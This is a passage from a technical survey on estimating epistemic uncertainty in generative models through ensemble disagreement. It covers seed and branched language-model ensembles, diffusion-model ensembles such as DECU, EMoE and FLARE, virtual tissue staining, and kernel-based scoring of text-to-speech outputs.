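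It seems safest to treat seed disagreement as a measure of how much a prediction depends on randomness in training. It can indicate which inputs a particular training recipe has learned less well, but its size is hard to compare between recipes because longer training or smaller initial weights can change it even when the data stay the same.

### Why larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement between ensemble members shrinks as the networks become more complex. Kirsch suggests that a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so comparing large networks means comparing averages.

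In the squares example, suppose half of all small models draw only black and the other half only white. With the identity kernel, two draws from the same model never differ, and the variance is 0.5. Then suppose each large model acts as a pool of ten independent small ones. The variance falls to 0.05, while the probability that two draws from the same large model differ rises to 0.45. The total is still 0.5, and nobody has learned anything about which colour is right. But nine-tenths of the disagreement has moved into the entropy term, where a user would mistake it for aleatoric uncertainty.

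Kirsch demonstrated this shrinkage in explicit ensembles of ensembles and observed a similar one in wider networks. The idea that wide networks contain such ensembles is still a hypothesis. Kirsch also extracted sub-models from a single large network to recover some of the lost disagreement. These sub-models are meant to be alternative predictors for the same input, unlike the experts in a language model.

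A random-feature regressor is a simpler model that passes its input through a layer of fixed random features and fits only the output weights. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves that an infinite ensemble of such models, each with more features than it needs to fit the data, makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The result is exact without a penalty on large weights and approximate with a small one. The variance among members therefore shows how much predictions would change with more capacity, and the paper concludes that it does not measure uncertainty in any conventional sense. That conclusion depends on how uncertainty is defined. If epistemic uncertainty includes whatever a better model could reduce, the variance reflects the part that extra width would remove, but not what remains unknown because the data are limited.

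### The cost of sharing training history

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, which makes late branching attractive. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement it loses. They used the spread, the fall in log loss from pooling, and trained small language models that predict text byte by byte. In each pair, the second model branched off after b bytes of training data per parameter, and both finished at T = 200. For comparison, they trained pairs with separate initial weights and data orders from the start. The share of spread lost to branching followed the approximate law

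share lost ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

A pair that branches halfway through training loses about 63 per cent of its spread (0.857 × 0.5^0.445 = 0.63). A pair that branches after a tenth of the training loses about 31 per cent (0.857 × 0.1^0.445 = 0.31). To keep 90 per cent of its spread, a pair would have to branch after only 0.8 per cent of the training.

The table compares the law with the measurements for the five model sizes used in the fit, from 2.7 to 170 million parameters. The measurements come from a different test text than the law, but a fit to that text gives almost the same curve.

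| Training shared by the pair | Spread kept, by the law | Spread kept, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 30% | 25–38% |

These savings are not worth the lost spread when the aim is to measure uncertainty. Two members that share the first half of their training use a quarter less computation in total than two trained separately, but their spread is almost two-thirds smaller. With ten members, sharing the first half saves 45 per cent of the computation.

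The law holds only within the measured range. Members that share all of their training are identical and have no spread, but the formula would leave them 14 per cent. The data also include only one parent model and one branch for each combination of size and branch point. The members' weights show the same pattern as their predictions. The correlation between the final weights of parent and branch ranged across model sizes from 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest branches and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest.

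Training only LoRA adapters reduces the spread between members even further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from the latest branch point, 62.5 per cent of the way through training. The pairs had between a quarter and a half of the spread of ordinary branches from the same point, and only 9 to 18 per cent of the spread of independently trained models. Raising the adapters' rank to half the model's width did not close the gap. The adapters also used a fresh optimiser and a different learning rate, so the small number of trainable weights may not be the only cause.

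Two adapters had low spread, but their pooled prediction was worse than that of a single model that had continued ordinary training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that other researchers found LoRA ensembles favourably diverse in classification, but those researchers compared them with ensembles whose members also shared a pretrained model, not with models trained separately from scratch.

Rewarding disagreement during training does not solve the problem either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained late-branching pairs of four sizes with an added loss term that rewarded the branch for differing from its parent. The spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous value, but the members' higher average loss cancelled 93 to 106 per cent of that increase. Most of the extra disagreement came from making one member worse. Greater disagreement therefore does not necessarily make an ensemble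 a better guide to epistemic uncertainty.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement depends only on differences between members, so an error common to all of them cancels. If every member's mean embedding moves by the same amount e, the pool moves by e too, and

‖(P_m + e) − (P̄ + e)‖² = ‖P_m − P̄‖²

The variance term stays the same, however far the members have moved from the truth. Their common error appears only in the bias.

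Errors that all members share can make up most of the reducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained two language models of 2.8 million parameters from separate seeds. Their average loss was 1.542 bits per byte, and pooling their predictions reduced it by 0.030. The estimated irreducible loss for this text is about 0.6 bits per byte, so a better model could remove roughly 0.9. Disagreement between the two models accounts for about 3 per cent of that, or 6 to 7 per cent after correcting for having only two members. The rest comes from errors that models of this size make whatever their seed. Disagreement also shrinks as these language models get larger, at a rate given in the section on text.

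An error shared by all the members can even grow while their disagreement falls, as in Gruber and Buettner's experiment with rare images of the digit zero. They trained 20 models on data with about 1 per cent of the usual number of zeros. During training, they generated zeros with every model and computed the variance with the RBF kernel. They could also estimate the bias, because InfiMNIST can produce any number of true zeros for comparison.

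After about five passes through the data, the models underwent mode collapse, in which a generator fails to reproduce a group that is rare in its training data. With further training the bias rose, while the variance kept falling, as it does when training succeeds. The pattern was the same with Laplacian and polynomial kernels. In overfitting, the variance rises and the bias falls.

Every model in this experiment had its own data set, so the ensemble was of the most varied kind in the earlier table. That did not help, because all 20 data sets were short of zeros. A user who saw only the variance would conclude that the models were becoming steadily more reliable on zeros. Gruber and Buettner repeated the experiment with rare 2s and with rare 3s. Neither digit collapsed, but the bias was still higher than with the normal number of images, as it was for zeros.

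Members that share a pretrained component may share its errors. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied world models, which predict what a robot will observe after an action. In their simulated task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a floor. A pretrained image network with frozen weights turns each camera frame into features, and a smaller network predicts the next features from the last three frames and the action. Khan and Šiljak trained three of these predictors on resampled data. Each predictor outputs a single point rather than a distribution, so their disagreement is the spread of the three points. The researchers also trained a small network to read the block's position from the features, so that they could measure errors in pixels.

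Under familiar conditions, disagreement tracked the one-step-ahead prediction error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the floor became slippery partway through 200 runs, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its value in identical runs without the change, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its value in those runs. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its value without the change.

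The frozen features were not the decisive cause, because a separate classifier could use them to distinguish slippery from normal runs, with a score of 0.77 where chance is 0.5 and 1 is perfect. The predictors made no use of the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed all visible motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3 per cent. The predictors did use the content of the earlier frames, since substituting frames from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65 per cent.

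A likely reason is that the training data contained only one level of friction. The block normally moved only while the disc pushed it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Learning to use earlier motion would therefore have barely improved the predictions of any of the three members. The features carried much less information about two other changes, one in friction and one in the response of the robot's arm, so the frozen network probably was a limitation in those cases.

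Khan and Šiljak infer that a more varied ensemble would not fix the failure on the slippery floor, because members that ignore the evidence of a change would not disagree about it. They did not test this with different image networks, and they trained their three predictors for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model. But the fully trained published model also ignored the block's motion. They favour a predictor that infers how objects respond from a short history of actions and their results. Varied training data would probably help with friction, but anything that stays constant in those data could cause the same failure.

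## Images: from digit generators to large diffusion models

InfiMNIST supplies unlimited digits, so Gruber and Buettner could train each model on its own data and check its output against the truth. Neither is possible with large models that generate photographic images, so researchers who want to estimate uncertainty in these models have to choose which part of the model to vary and how to compare the resulting pictures.

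### Digits and faces

Gruber and Buettner's main image experiment used the 20 diffusion models described earlier, each trained for 40 passes through its own set of 60,000 images. These models take the digit to draw as an input. After every second pass, the researchers generated 20 images of each digit with each model, 4,000 images each time, and compared them pixel by pixel with the RBF kernel.

The bias reached its lowest point after about 5 passes and settled after 10, while the variance took about 20 passes to settle. Neither rose again, so the models did not overfit. Later snapshots of a model are strongly correlated, which limits the gain from pooling them and suggests that each model stays near one solution instead of moving between equally good ones.

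Digits with a higher kernel entropy, computed from a single model, also had a higher kernel score, and digits with a higher variance had a higher squared MMD from the true images. Both relations were close to linear, with correlations around 0.95, but each correlation compares only ten digits and both relations are partly built into the formulas (discussed in the section on testing). Entropy was less closely related to the squared MMD, as was variance to the kernel score. This pattern is what we would expect if entropy reflects how varied a digit is and variance reflects how well the models have learned it.

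The relation between variance and squared MMD was no weaker when all the members trained on the same data set. Correlation does not depend on scale, so this result supports using seed ensembles to rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty but not to measure its size. The findings also held with two other kernels, except that variance had a strong negative correlation with the kernel score under a polynomial kernel.

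For a larger test, Gruber and Buettner trained 12 generative adversarial networks (GANs) on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in colour at 64 by 64 pixels. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. They drew 20 faces from each model at each stage of training and compared the squared MMD of single models with that of the pool. The pool did better at the stages where the variance was high. By the ensemble identity, the average squared MMD of the members exceeds that of the pool by exactly the variance term, so this result confirms that the estimates behave as expected on colour photographs. The experiment does not test whether disagreement can identify bad pictures, because these models take no input that could be easy or hard.

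### Pixels or features

Pixel distance works acceptably for small, simple digits, but it does not measure whether two pictures show the same thing. Suppose a black image of 28 by 28 pixels contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, 20 from white to black and 20 from black to white. Replacing it with a horizontal line of the same length that crosses its position changes only 38, and erasing it changes 20. With the RBF kernel and g = 1/784, the similarity to the original is 0.975 for the blank image but 0.950 for the shifted line, whether the line moves one pixel or ten.

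This affects which disagreements count most, but it does not make identical models appear to disagree, because the variance term is zero for identical distributions under any kernel. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) computed pixel-based uncertainty for pictures from a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The pictures with the highest scores mostly had cluttered backgrounds and those with the lowest scores had plain ones, whatever the quality of the main object. In a patch of gravel, for example, many pixels can change without anyone noticing. The paper found the same fault in BayesDiff, a 2024 method by Kou and colleagues that tracks pixel variance through the denoising steps.

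The usual remedy is to compare embeddings from a pretrained network, called a feature extractor, instead. Jazbec and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The kernel methods need no changes, because a kernel on embeddings also defines a kernel on the pictures. For example, the kernel inception distance, a common measure of image quality, is a squared MMD on features from Inception, an image classifier.

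Features can also miss differences that matter, as the example of the 5 mg and 50 mg doses showed for text. Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, warn that because Inception learned from everyday photographs, a score based on it can be good for microscope images that look realistic but have the wrong tissue structure. Jazbec and colleagues concede that relying on CLIP restricts their method to natural images, which excludes other uses of diffusion models, such as generating molecules.

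### What shared noise measures

Members of a diffusion ensemble that start from different noise produce different pictures even when the members are identical, so separating this variety from disagreement takes several pictures from each member. Most methods for large models therefore start every member from the same noise. Identical members then produce identical pictures, so a single picture from each can reveal a difference between them.

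Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, justify the practice with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance between members at fixed noise + variance over noise of the members' average output

Treating the variance at fixed noise as epistemic and the rest as aleatoric works only if all members respond to noise in the same way. Suppose a model draws a black square when its noise number is negative and a white one otherwise, with equal probability. The table pairs this model with three others. The variances are of brightness, and the squared MMD uses the RBF kernel with g = 1.

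| Second model | Variance at fixed noise | Variance from noise | Squared MMD between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the same rule | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Follows the reverse rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always draws black | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.316 |

The model with the reverse rule draws black and white exactly as often as the original, so the two have the same distribution and are equally good. Yet with shared noise, they disagree twice as much as the pair in which one model never draws white. Comparing members on shared noise therefore measures whether they turn the same noise into the same picture, which is a stricter requirement than having the same distribution.

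If two members make the same picture from every noise value, their distributions must match, but making different pictures does not prove that the distributions differ. More generally, for any kernel k that gives a picture a similarity of 1 to itself, the squared MMD between two members is at most the average of 2 − 2k(x, y) over pictures x and y made from the same noise. Members that share nearly all their weights probably respond to noise in much the same way, which is less likely for networks trained separately from different starting weights.

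A small change to the estimator of the variance term keeps the benefit of shared noise without this problem. Every model gets the same m noise samples, with m at least 2, and the between-model similarity B excludes pairs of pictures made from the same noise. The remaining pairs have independent noise, so W − B is again unbiased, however each model uses its noise. If the models are identical, W and B average the same values and the estimate is exactly zero, with no sampling error. The methods described below compare only pictures or internal activations that come from the same noise.

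### Retraining half a million weights

DECU (Diffusion Ensembles for Capturing Uncertainty) makes ensembles of diffusion models practical by retraining only a small part of the model. In *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, Berry, Brando and Meger (2024) started from a pretrained model that generates 256 by 256 pixel images of ImageNet classes. The model works in a latent space, where each image is compressed to 64 by 64 by 3 numbers, and a decoder expands the result at the end. They froze the denoising network and the decoder and trained only the layer that turns a class label into a vector. This leaves 512,000 weights to train, about 512 per class, instead of 456 million.

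They trained five members, each with random starting weights for this layer. Training each member took seven days on one A100 processor and used 28 million images, counting repeats, compared with 214 million for a full model. They deliberately made the training data uneven, so that 100 classes had one image each, another 100 had 10 each, another 100 had 100 each, and the remaining 700 had all of their roughly 1,300 images.

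To measure disagreement, Berry and colleagues run one randomly chosen member from noise to a branching point, then let all five continue separately from the same partly denoised picture. Their sampler adds no noise of its own, so each member's next step is a single point μ in latent space. The estimate for M members is

Î = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)]

This is a pairwise-distance estimator, which replaces a difficult integral with distances between members. If all members agree, every exponential is 1 and the estimate is 0. If they are very far apart, only each member's comparison with itself contributes, and the estimate approaches its maximum of ln M. For two members at a distance of 1, the estimate is 0.38 and the maximum is 0.69.

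The exponential in this formula is an RBF kernel with g = 1, so the estimator is closely related to the variance term. For members that each output a single point, the variance term is 1 minus the average kernel value over all pairs, including self-pairs. This gives 0.32 for the same two members. The estimator and the variance term are nearly equal when members are close together.

Berry and colleagues present the result as an estimate of mutual information, but that is hard to defend for a sampler without noise. When each member outputs a single point, any difference between the points is enough to identify which member produced the output. The exact mutual information is then ln 5 whenever all five points differ, even slightly. The graded values come from the chosen distance, and rescaling the latent space would change them. They can still be useful for ranking classes.

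The estimate rises towards ln 5 (about 1.61) as the members move away from the branching point. To avoid this ceiling, the published scores measure disagreement over only the last of 200 denoising steps, averaged over eight noise samples per class. Classes with fewer training images had higher scores on average, although the distributions overlapped.

The researchers also compared finished pictures from the five members using structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical images. The table gives the average index for classes with different numbers of training images. The noise level runs from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished picture).

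| Noise level at the branching point | 1 image | 10 images | 100 images | 1,300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 750 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 250 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Going from one training image to ten barely changes the agreement, but going from 100 to 1,300 clearly raises it, except at the latest branching point. The standard deviations within each group of classes are between 0.03 and 0.14, so an individual class can easily depart from this trend.

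Two features of the experiment make its results harder to interpret. Each ensemble member trained on its own random images of the small classes, but all members trained on the same images of the large ones. The large classes therefore had more data and less variation in data between members, and both should reduce disagreement. The frozen denoising network had also presumably learned from all of ImageNet, including the classes that the experiment treats as rare. If so, DECU would measure how well a member has learned which label vector makes the network generate a class, rather than how well the model has learned what the class looks like.

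### Sampling weights around one trained model

DECU gives a score for each class, but a user often wants to know whether one particular picture is bad. Jazbec and colleagues estimate this without any retraining. They apply the Laplace approximation, the bell-shaped distribution around trained weights mentioned earlier, to the last layer of a finished diffusion model. In their largest model, this layer has about 18,000 of 500 million weights. Their procedure has four steps:

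1. Generate a picture from some noise with the original model.
2. Draw five new sets of last-layer weights and generate a picture from the same noise with each.
3. Turn all the pictures into CLIP embeddings and compute the variance v of each feature across them.
4. Score the original picture by the entropy of a normal distribution with these variances, which is half the sum of ln(v + σ²) over the features, plus a constant.

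The constant σ = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when all the pictures are identical. Taking logarithms also prevents a few features with very large variances from dominating the score. Jazbec and colleagues consider the result mainly epistemic because only the weights change. They leave the aleatoric part for future work, so the method has no counterpart to the entropy term.

To test the score, they generated 12,000 ImageNet pictures with random classes and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They judged the selection by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the Inception features of generated and real pictures. A lower FID means a better match. Precision is the percentage of generated pictures that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the percentage of real pictures that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. The realism score, an older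 measure, rates a picture by its distance from a reference set of real pictures. The table shows the results for the 256-by-256-pixel model.

| How the 10,000 pictures were chosen | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Disagreement in CLIP features | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| CLIP disagreement and realism combined | 7.60 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

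Disagreement in feature space clearly beats BayesDiff. The realism score gives much better precision, but combining it with disagreement gives the best FID. The two scores are only weakly correlated (−0.27), so disagreement adds information that the realism score, which measures distance to real pictures, lacks. One drawback is that filtering reduces variety, because it removes more pictures from classes with higher uncertainty, and recall falls.

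Selecting pictures by disagreement works better than selecting them by a model's own probability density. For another model, at 128 by 128 pixels, selecting by disagreement reduced the FID to 10.14, from 11.31 for a random choice. Keeping the pictures with the highest density raised it to 11.86. Those pictures had simple shapes and clean backgrounds.

The method takes considerable extra computation, but the amount can be reduced. Generating a picture normally takes 50 runs of the denoising network, and five extra pictures add another 250. With just one extra picture made in 25 runs, the 128-pixel model still reached an FID of 10.36, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement with a tenth of the extra computation. The method also improved selection for a flow-matching model, lowering the FID from 11.80 to 10.48.

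Another way to get many sets of weights is to train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of a second network. One training run can then supply a whole ensemble. Chan, Molina and Metzler proposed this for diffusion models in 2024. Jazbec and colleagues describe its use for inverse problems such as super-resolution, the recovery of a sharp picture from a coarse one. They note that it requires modifying and retraining the model, and that it gives no estimates for models whose only input is a class label. Pixel-based comparison suits inverse problems better than free generation, because the coarse picture already determines where most things are.

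### Experts inside the denoiser

EMoE (Epistemic Mixture of Experts) estimates epistemic uncertainty without retraining the model or finishing the image. It uses a text-to-image model that contains several experts and normally combines their outputs. Unlike the experts in the previous section, these were not trained together. Berry and colleagues used a model assembled from four public versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, that other people had already tuned for styles such as photographs, anime and concept art. They estimate that training one such model from scratch would take about 150,000 GPU-hours and cost $600,000.

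EMoE splits the computation into four branches at the first layer with experts, one per expert. All four start from the same prompt and noise. In later expert layers, every branch uses the ordinary combination of experts, so the branches differ only in what the first layer passed on. Each branch has 81,920 activations in the middle of the denoising network. The uncertainty score for the prompt is the variance of each activation across the four branches, averaged over all activations. The score is available after one denoising step, so a program could reject a prompt before generating the image.

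These activations provide a feature space from the generator itself, so no outside network such as CLIP is needed. Berry and colleagues found that disagreement between the activations tracked quality better than disagreement between the network's outputs, which are slightly denoised latent images.

For ordinary English prompts, the effect is small. When 40,000 photograph captions were sorted into four equal groups by uncertainty, the average CLIP-based score for how well the pictures matched the captions fell steadily from 31.58 in the most certain group to 31.22 in the least certain, a difference of about 1 per cent. The score did not fall steadily when the captions were sorted by DECU's estimate or by the entropy of the weights given to the experts.

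Changing the language had a much larger effect. Translating 10,000 captions into Finnish lowered the average match to the original English caption from 31.4 to 16.4 and raised the average uncertainty from 0.37 to 0.48. A randomly chosen Finnish prompt had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for DECU. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average match had a correlation of −0.79. Of the Finnish captions containing "pizza", a word the two languages share, 47 per cent were in the most certain quarter.

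The pictures generated from Finnish prompts scored higher than those from English prompts on a measure of visual appeal that doesn't depend on the prompt. The model produced attractive pictures of the wrong things, so testing image quality alone would not have revealed the failure.

It is less clear whether the score measures a lack of knowledge about the prompt, since a model specialized in photographs and one specialized in anime could disagree about a caption that both handle well. Berry and colleagues partly address this with a second ensemble, made from four successive releases of Stable Diffusion, where disagreement was still informative. The score adds a modest amount of time. Generating a picture took 3.6 seconds without it and 4.5 seconds with it, while generating four complete pictures took 12.3 seconds.

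### A criticism of the earlier estimates

In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (February 2026), Gupta, Meyer and colleagues argued that existing methods either mix the two kinds of uncertainty or ignore most of the network. BayesDiff adds up all the variance that arises during denoising, including the random noise that many samplers inject at each step, so a high total may reflect only the sampler's randomness. They raised a similar objection to methods that perturb the weights, including the hypernetwork. They also objected that last-layer approximations leave out uncertainty in earlier layers.

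The two objections do not apply equally to every method. Jazbec and colleagues hold all the noise fixed while they change the weights, so injected noise cannot inflate their score, but they vary only the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues start from a single denoising step. Write x_t for the picture at step t and ε(x_t) for the network's estimate of the noise in it. The next picture is

x_{t−1} = a x_t − b ε(x_t) + fresh noise

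where a and b are known constants for that step. For a given x_t, the variance of the fresh noise counts as aleatoric. Uncertainty about the weights enters only through ε, and it contributes b²JΣJᵀ. In this expression, Σ is the covariance of the weights under a Laplace approximation, J contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights, and Jᵀ is its transpose. The epistemic covariance C then builds up from step to step:

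C_{t−1} = a² C_t + b² JΣJᵀ

Computing this for every weight of a large network is impractical. Their method, FLARE, picks a random subset of weights from all layers instead of taking the last layer. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the derivatives, the relative error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weights chosen.

They tested FLARE on three kinds of artificial curve. For each method, they kept the generated curves with the lowest uncertainty and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the training data. The table gives the classifier's score, where 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

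| Method used for filtering | Sine waves | Waves of changing frequency | Damped waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| FLARE | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These are strong results for simple data, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet applied FLARE to images. The last-layer method in the table applies FLARE only to the last layer and does not use CLIP features, so the comparison does not show that FLARE would beat Jazbec and colleagues' method on photographs. The formula also follows one path from noise to output and leaves out how the network's output would change if an earlier step had produced a slightly different x_t.

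This method defines aleatoric uncertainty more narrowly than usual, counting only the noise injected at each step. Gupta and colleagues note that this term disappears for samplers that inject none. A model with such a sampler still produces many different pictures, because the starting noise varies. FLARE holds that noise fixed too, so its epistemic score depends on how much a given picture would change with the weights. As with the reversed black-and-white model, individual pictures can change a great deal while their overall distribution stays the same.

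### Disagreement and error in tissue images

Comparing pixels makes more sense when the input fixes the layout of the output, as it does in virtual staining. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make structures visible. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin, shows the general architecture, while Sirius Red shows collagen, which builds up as a liver scars. Siddiqui and colleagues trained models to recolour images of routinely stained mouse liver as if they had been stained with Sirius Red, so that laboratories could measure collagen without a second slice.

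The study used liver slices from 35 mice, 30 for training and 5 for testing, cut into square tiles. The two stains came from different slices of the same liver, so no tile had an exact counterpart in the other stain, and the models learned from two unmatched collections. The study compared five families of GANs and one family of diffusion models, each in three sizes and with three amounts of training data, for a total of 54 configurations.

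The main measure of error was the difference between real and generated slides in the share of tissue that consists of collagen, as measured by a separate, fixed network. The average error ranged from 0.8 to 17.1 percentage points across the 54 configurations, although measures of visual quality hardly differed among most of the GANs. For CycleGAN, the oldest of the five GAN designs, the medium-sized model trained on all the data had an error of 0.8 points and the largest had 8.5, although their visual scores were almost the same. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because there were only five test animals and one training run per configuration.

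Siddiqui and colleagues then retrained the best configuration of each family several times with different random seeds and mapped the variance between the members' outputs across each image. Visual quality, collagen error and agreement between members were largely independent. GAN families with similar visual quality differed substantially in both collagen error and agreement, and a family whose members agreed did not necessarily have low collagen error.

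The way these models train makes such a result plausible. In CycleGAN, for example, the generated picture must look like a real Sirius Red slide, and a second network must be able to turn it back into the original. A picture with too much collagen may meet both requirements. If every seed produces the same excess, the members agree and the error is all bias. If several amounts of collagen meet the requirements and different seeds produce different amounts, the members disagree. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using this disagreement to flag such tiles.

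Their comparison is between six model families, so it doesn't establish whether disagreement can show which of a given model's tiles are wrong. Nobody can check this pixel by pixel on their data, because the tiles have no exact counterparts. The link can be strong where matched images exist. They cite a study of virtual cell staining in which an ensemble's uncertainty correlated with the error of each tile at about 0.83. The models in that study trained on matched pairs, so training directly penalised a wrong amount of stain.

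## Audio: long waveforms and outputs of unequal length

A written sentence does not fix the timing of speech the way the input image in virtual staining fixes where everything in the output belongs. Two good readings can differ in pace, pauses and pitch, and if one word takes longer, every later sound moves. *Ensemble prosody prediction for expressive speech synthesis* (2023) combined two predictors of prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The predictors produced audibly different readings, and automatically choosing between them worked better than using either one alone. Members of a speech ensemble can therefore disagree about delivery without any of them being wrong.

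### The text-to-speech experiment

Gruber and Buettner trained Glow-TTS, a text-to-speech flow model, on LJSpeech, a set of 13,100 recordings of one woman reading aloud. They used a seed ensemble, in which every model trained on the same random 90 per cent of the recordings but started from different weights. The ensemble had ten models according to the main text and twelve according to the appendix. Training lasted 100 passes through the data, or about 37,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, each model generated ten waveforms for each of 100 test sentences. As with the digits, the kernel entropy came from a single model.

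The entropy started very low, rose until about step 10,000 and then levelled off. The kernel score and the variance settled at about the same time, and the models did not overfit. From then on, entropy and kernel score were strongly negatively correlated across the test sentences. Sentences with more varied outputs had better scores, the opposite of the pattern for digits.

Gruber and Buettner think the model predicts too narrow a distribution for sentences it fits badly, and that successful training has to widen it. A rule that treats high entropy as high risk would then withhold the best-scoring sentences and allow the worst. Reversing the rule would work for this model, but a user would have to score some outputs against real recordings to know that. Gruber and Buettner cite the negative correlation as a reason not to expect kernel entropy to work in every new setting.

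The variance also started very small, so both terms were low when the speech models had barely begun to learn. At that stage, the models must have shared most of their error. The digit generators' variance, by contrast, started high and fell.

### Where the minus sign comes from

Part of the negative correlation is built into the kernel score. By its definition,

kernel score = −(kernel entropy) − 2 × (average similarity of the outputs to the recording)

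If similarity to the recording stays the same, a rise in entropy improves the score by lowering it. Entropy and the score correlate positively only if similarity falls fast enough as the outputs become more varied. The table shows both cases for two invented sentences.

| Model and sentence | Similarity between outputs | Similarity to the recording | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, sentence A | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
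| Good model, sentence B | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Poor model, sentence A | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.95 | −0.65 |
| Poor model, sentence B | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.85 | −0.75 |

For the good model, the recording is as similar to the outputs as they are to one another, and the sentence with higher entropy has the worse score. The poor model's outputs are equally far from both recordings, so the sentence with higher entropy has the better score. The correlation changes sign when similarity to the recording falls by less than half as much as similarity between the outputs. A negative correlation therefore fits Gruber and Buettner's reading, but it could also arise if the kernel is barely sensitive to whether the speech is right.

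Other measures of entropy and error can give a correlation of the opposite sign for synthetic speech. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, studied CosyVoice 2, which generates speech as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Across 200 difficult test sentences, they found a correlation of +0.64 between the average entropy of the token probabilities and the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong. Unlike the kernel score, this error measure has no term that favours varied outputs, so it has no built-in negative relationship with entropy.

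### Length, padding and alignment

Gruber and Buettner compared raw waveforms, which are lists of air-pressure values. These lists often had more than 100,000 entries, or about 4.5 seconds at LJSpeech's 22,050 values per second. A digit image has 784. They added zeros to the shorter clips to make the lengths equal and used the Laplacian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖₁ / L)

where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences and L is the length of the longest clip generated for that sentence at that stage of training. The exponent is therefore minus the average difference per time point.

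This average is very sensitive to timing. Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and one clip is a steady 200 Hz tone, roughly the pitch of a woman's voice, with a peak of 0.2. The next table gives its similarity to three other clips of the same length. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel uses the average squared difference instead.

| Second clip | Laplacian kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The same tone, 2.5 milliseconds later | 0.78 | 0.92 |
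| A 300 Hz tone of the same loudness | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Silence | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A delay of 2.5 milliseconds is half a cycle of the tone, so the peaks of one clip meet the troughs of the other. The two clips sound the same, yet silence scores as a better match under both kernels. Vowels in speech are nearly periodic, so small shifts have a similar effect.

The effect of a pause depends on where it falls. Half a second of silence at the end of a clip is identical to the zeros that pad a shorter clip, so it creates no difference between the two, but the same silence at the start delays every sound in the sentence.

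One long clip changes all the comparisons, because L depends on it. For example, if ten five-second clips have an average difference of 0.16 from each other and 0.13 from silence, the kernel entropy is −0.85. If one clip mistakenly lasts ten seconds instead, L doubles and the average difference between any two of the other nine falls to 0.08. The entropy drops to −0.91, so the outputs look more consistent even though one of them has obviously failed.

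Because L varies, the kernel changes between sentences and between stages of training. The kernel-score theorem assumes a kernel that does not depend on the outputs, so its guarantees do not strictly apply here. Even with a fixed kernel, misalignment can make the entropy term largely reflect differences in timing.

Gruber and Buettner attribute the low entropy at the start of the curve to the very short clips that the models produced at first. But the kernel divides by the length of the longest clip, so short clips alone do not lower the entropy. The early clips must also have been quiet or unusually alike.

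However, short clips would directly worsen the kernel score. If the longest generated clip lasts 0.5 seconds and the recording lasts 6, the kernel compares the remaining 5.5 seconds of the recording with zeros but divides by the length of the 0.5-second clip. If the recording's average absolute value is 0.05, those 5.5 seconds alone add 0.55 to the average difference and multiply the similarity by 0.58, whatever the short clip contains.

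Length can also bias methods based on probabilities. When Liu and colleagues trained CosyVoice 2 to favour likelier token sequences, the model sometimes learned to stop speaking too early. A product of fewer probabilities is usually larger, so stopping early can raise the reward. They had to adjust the training to suppress this.

### Why the Laplacian kernel

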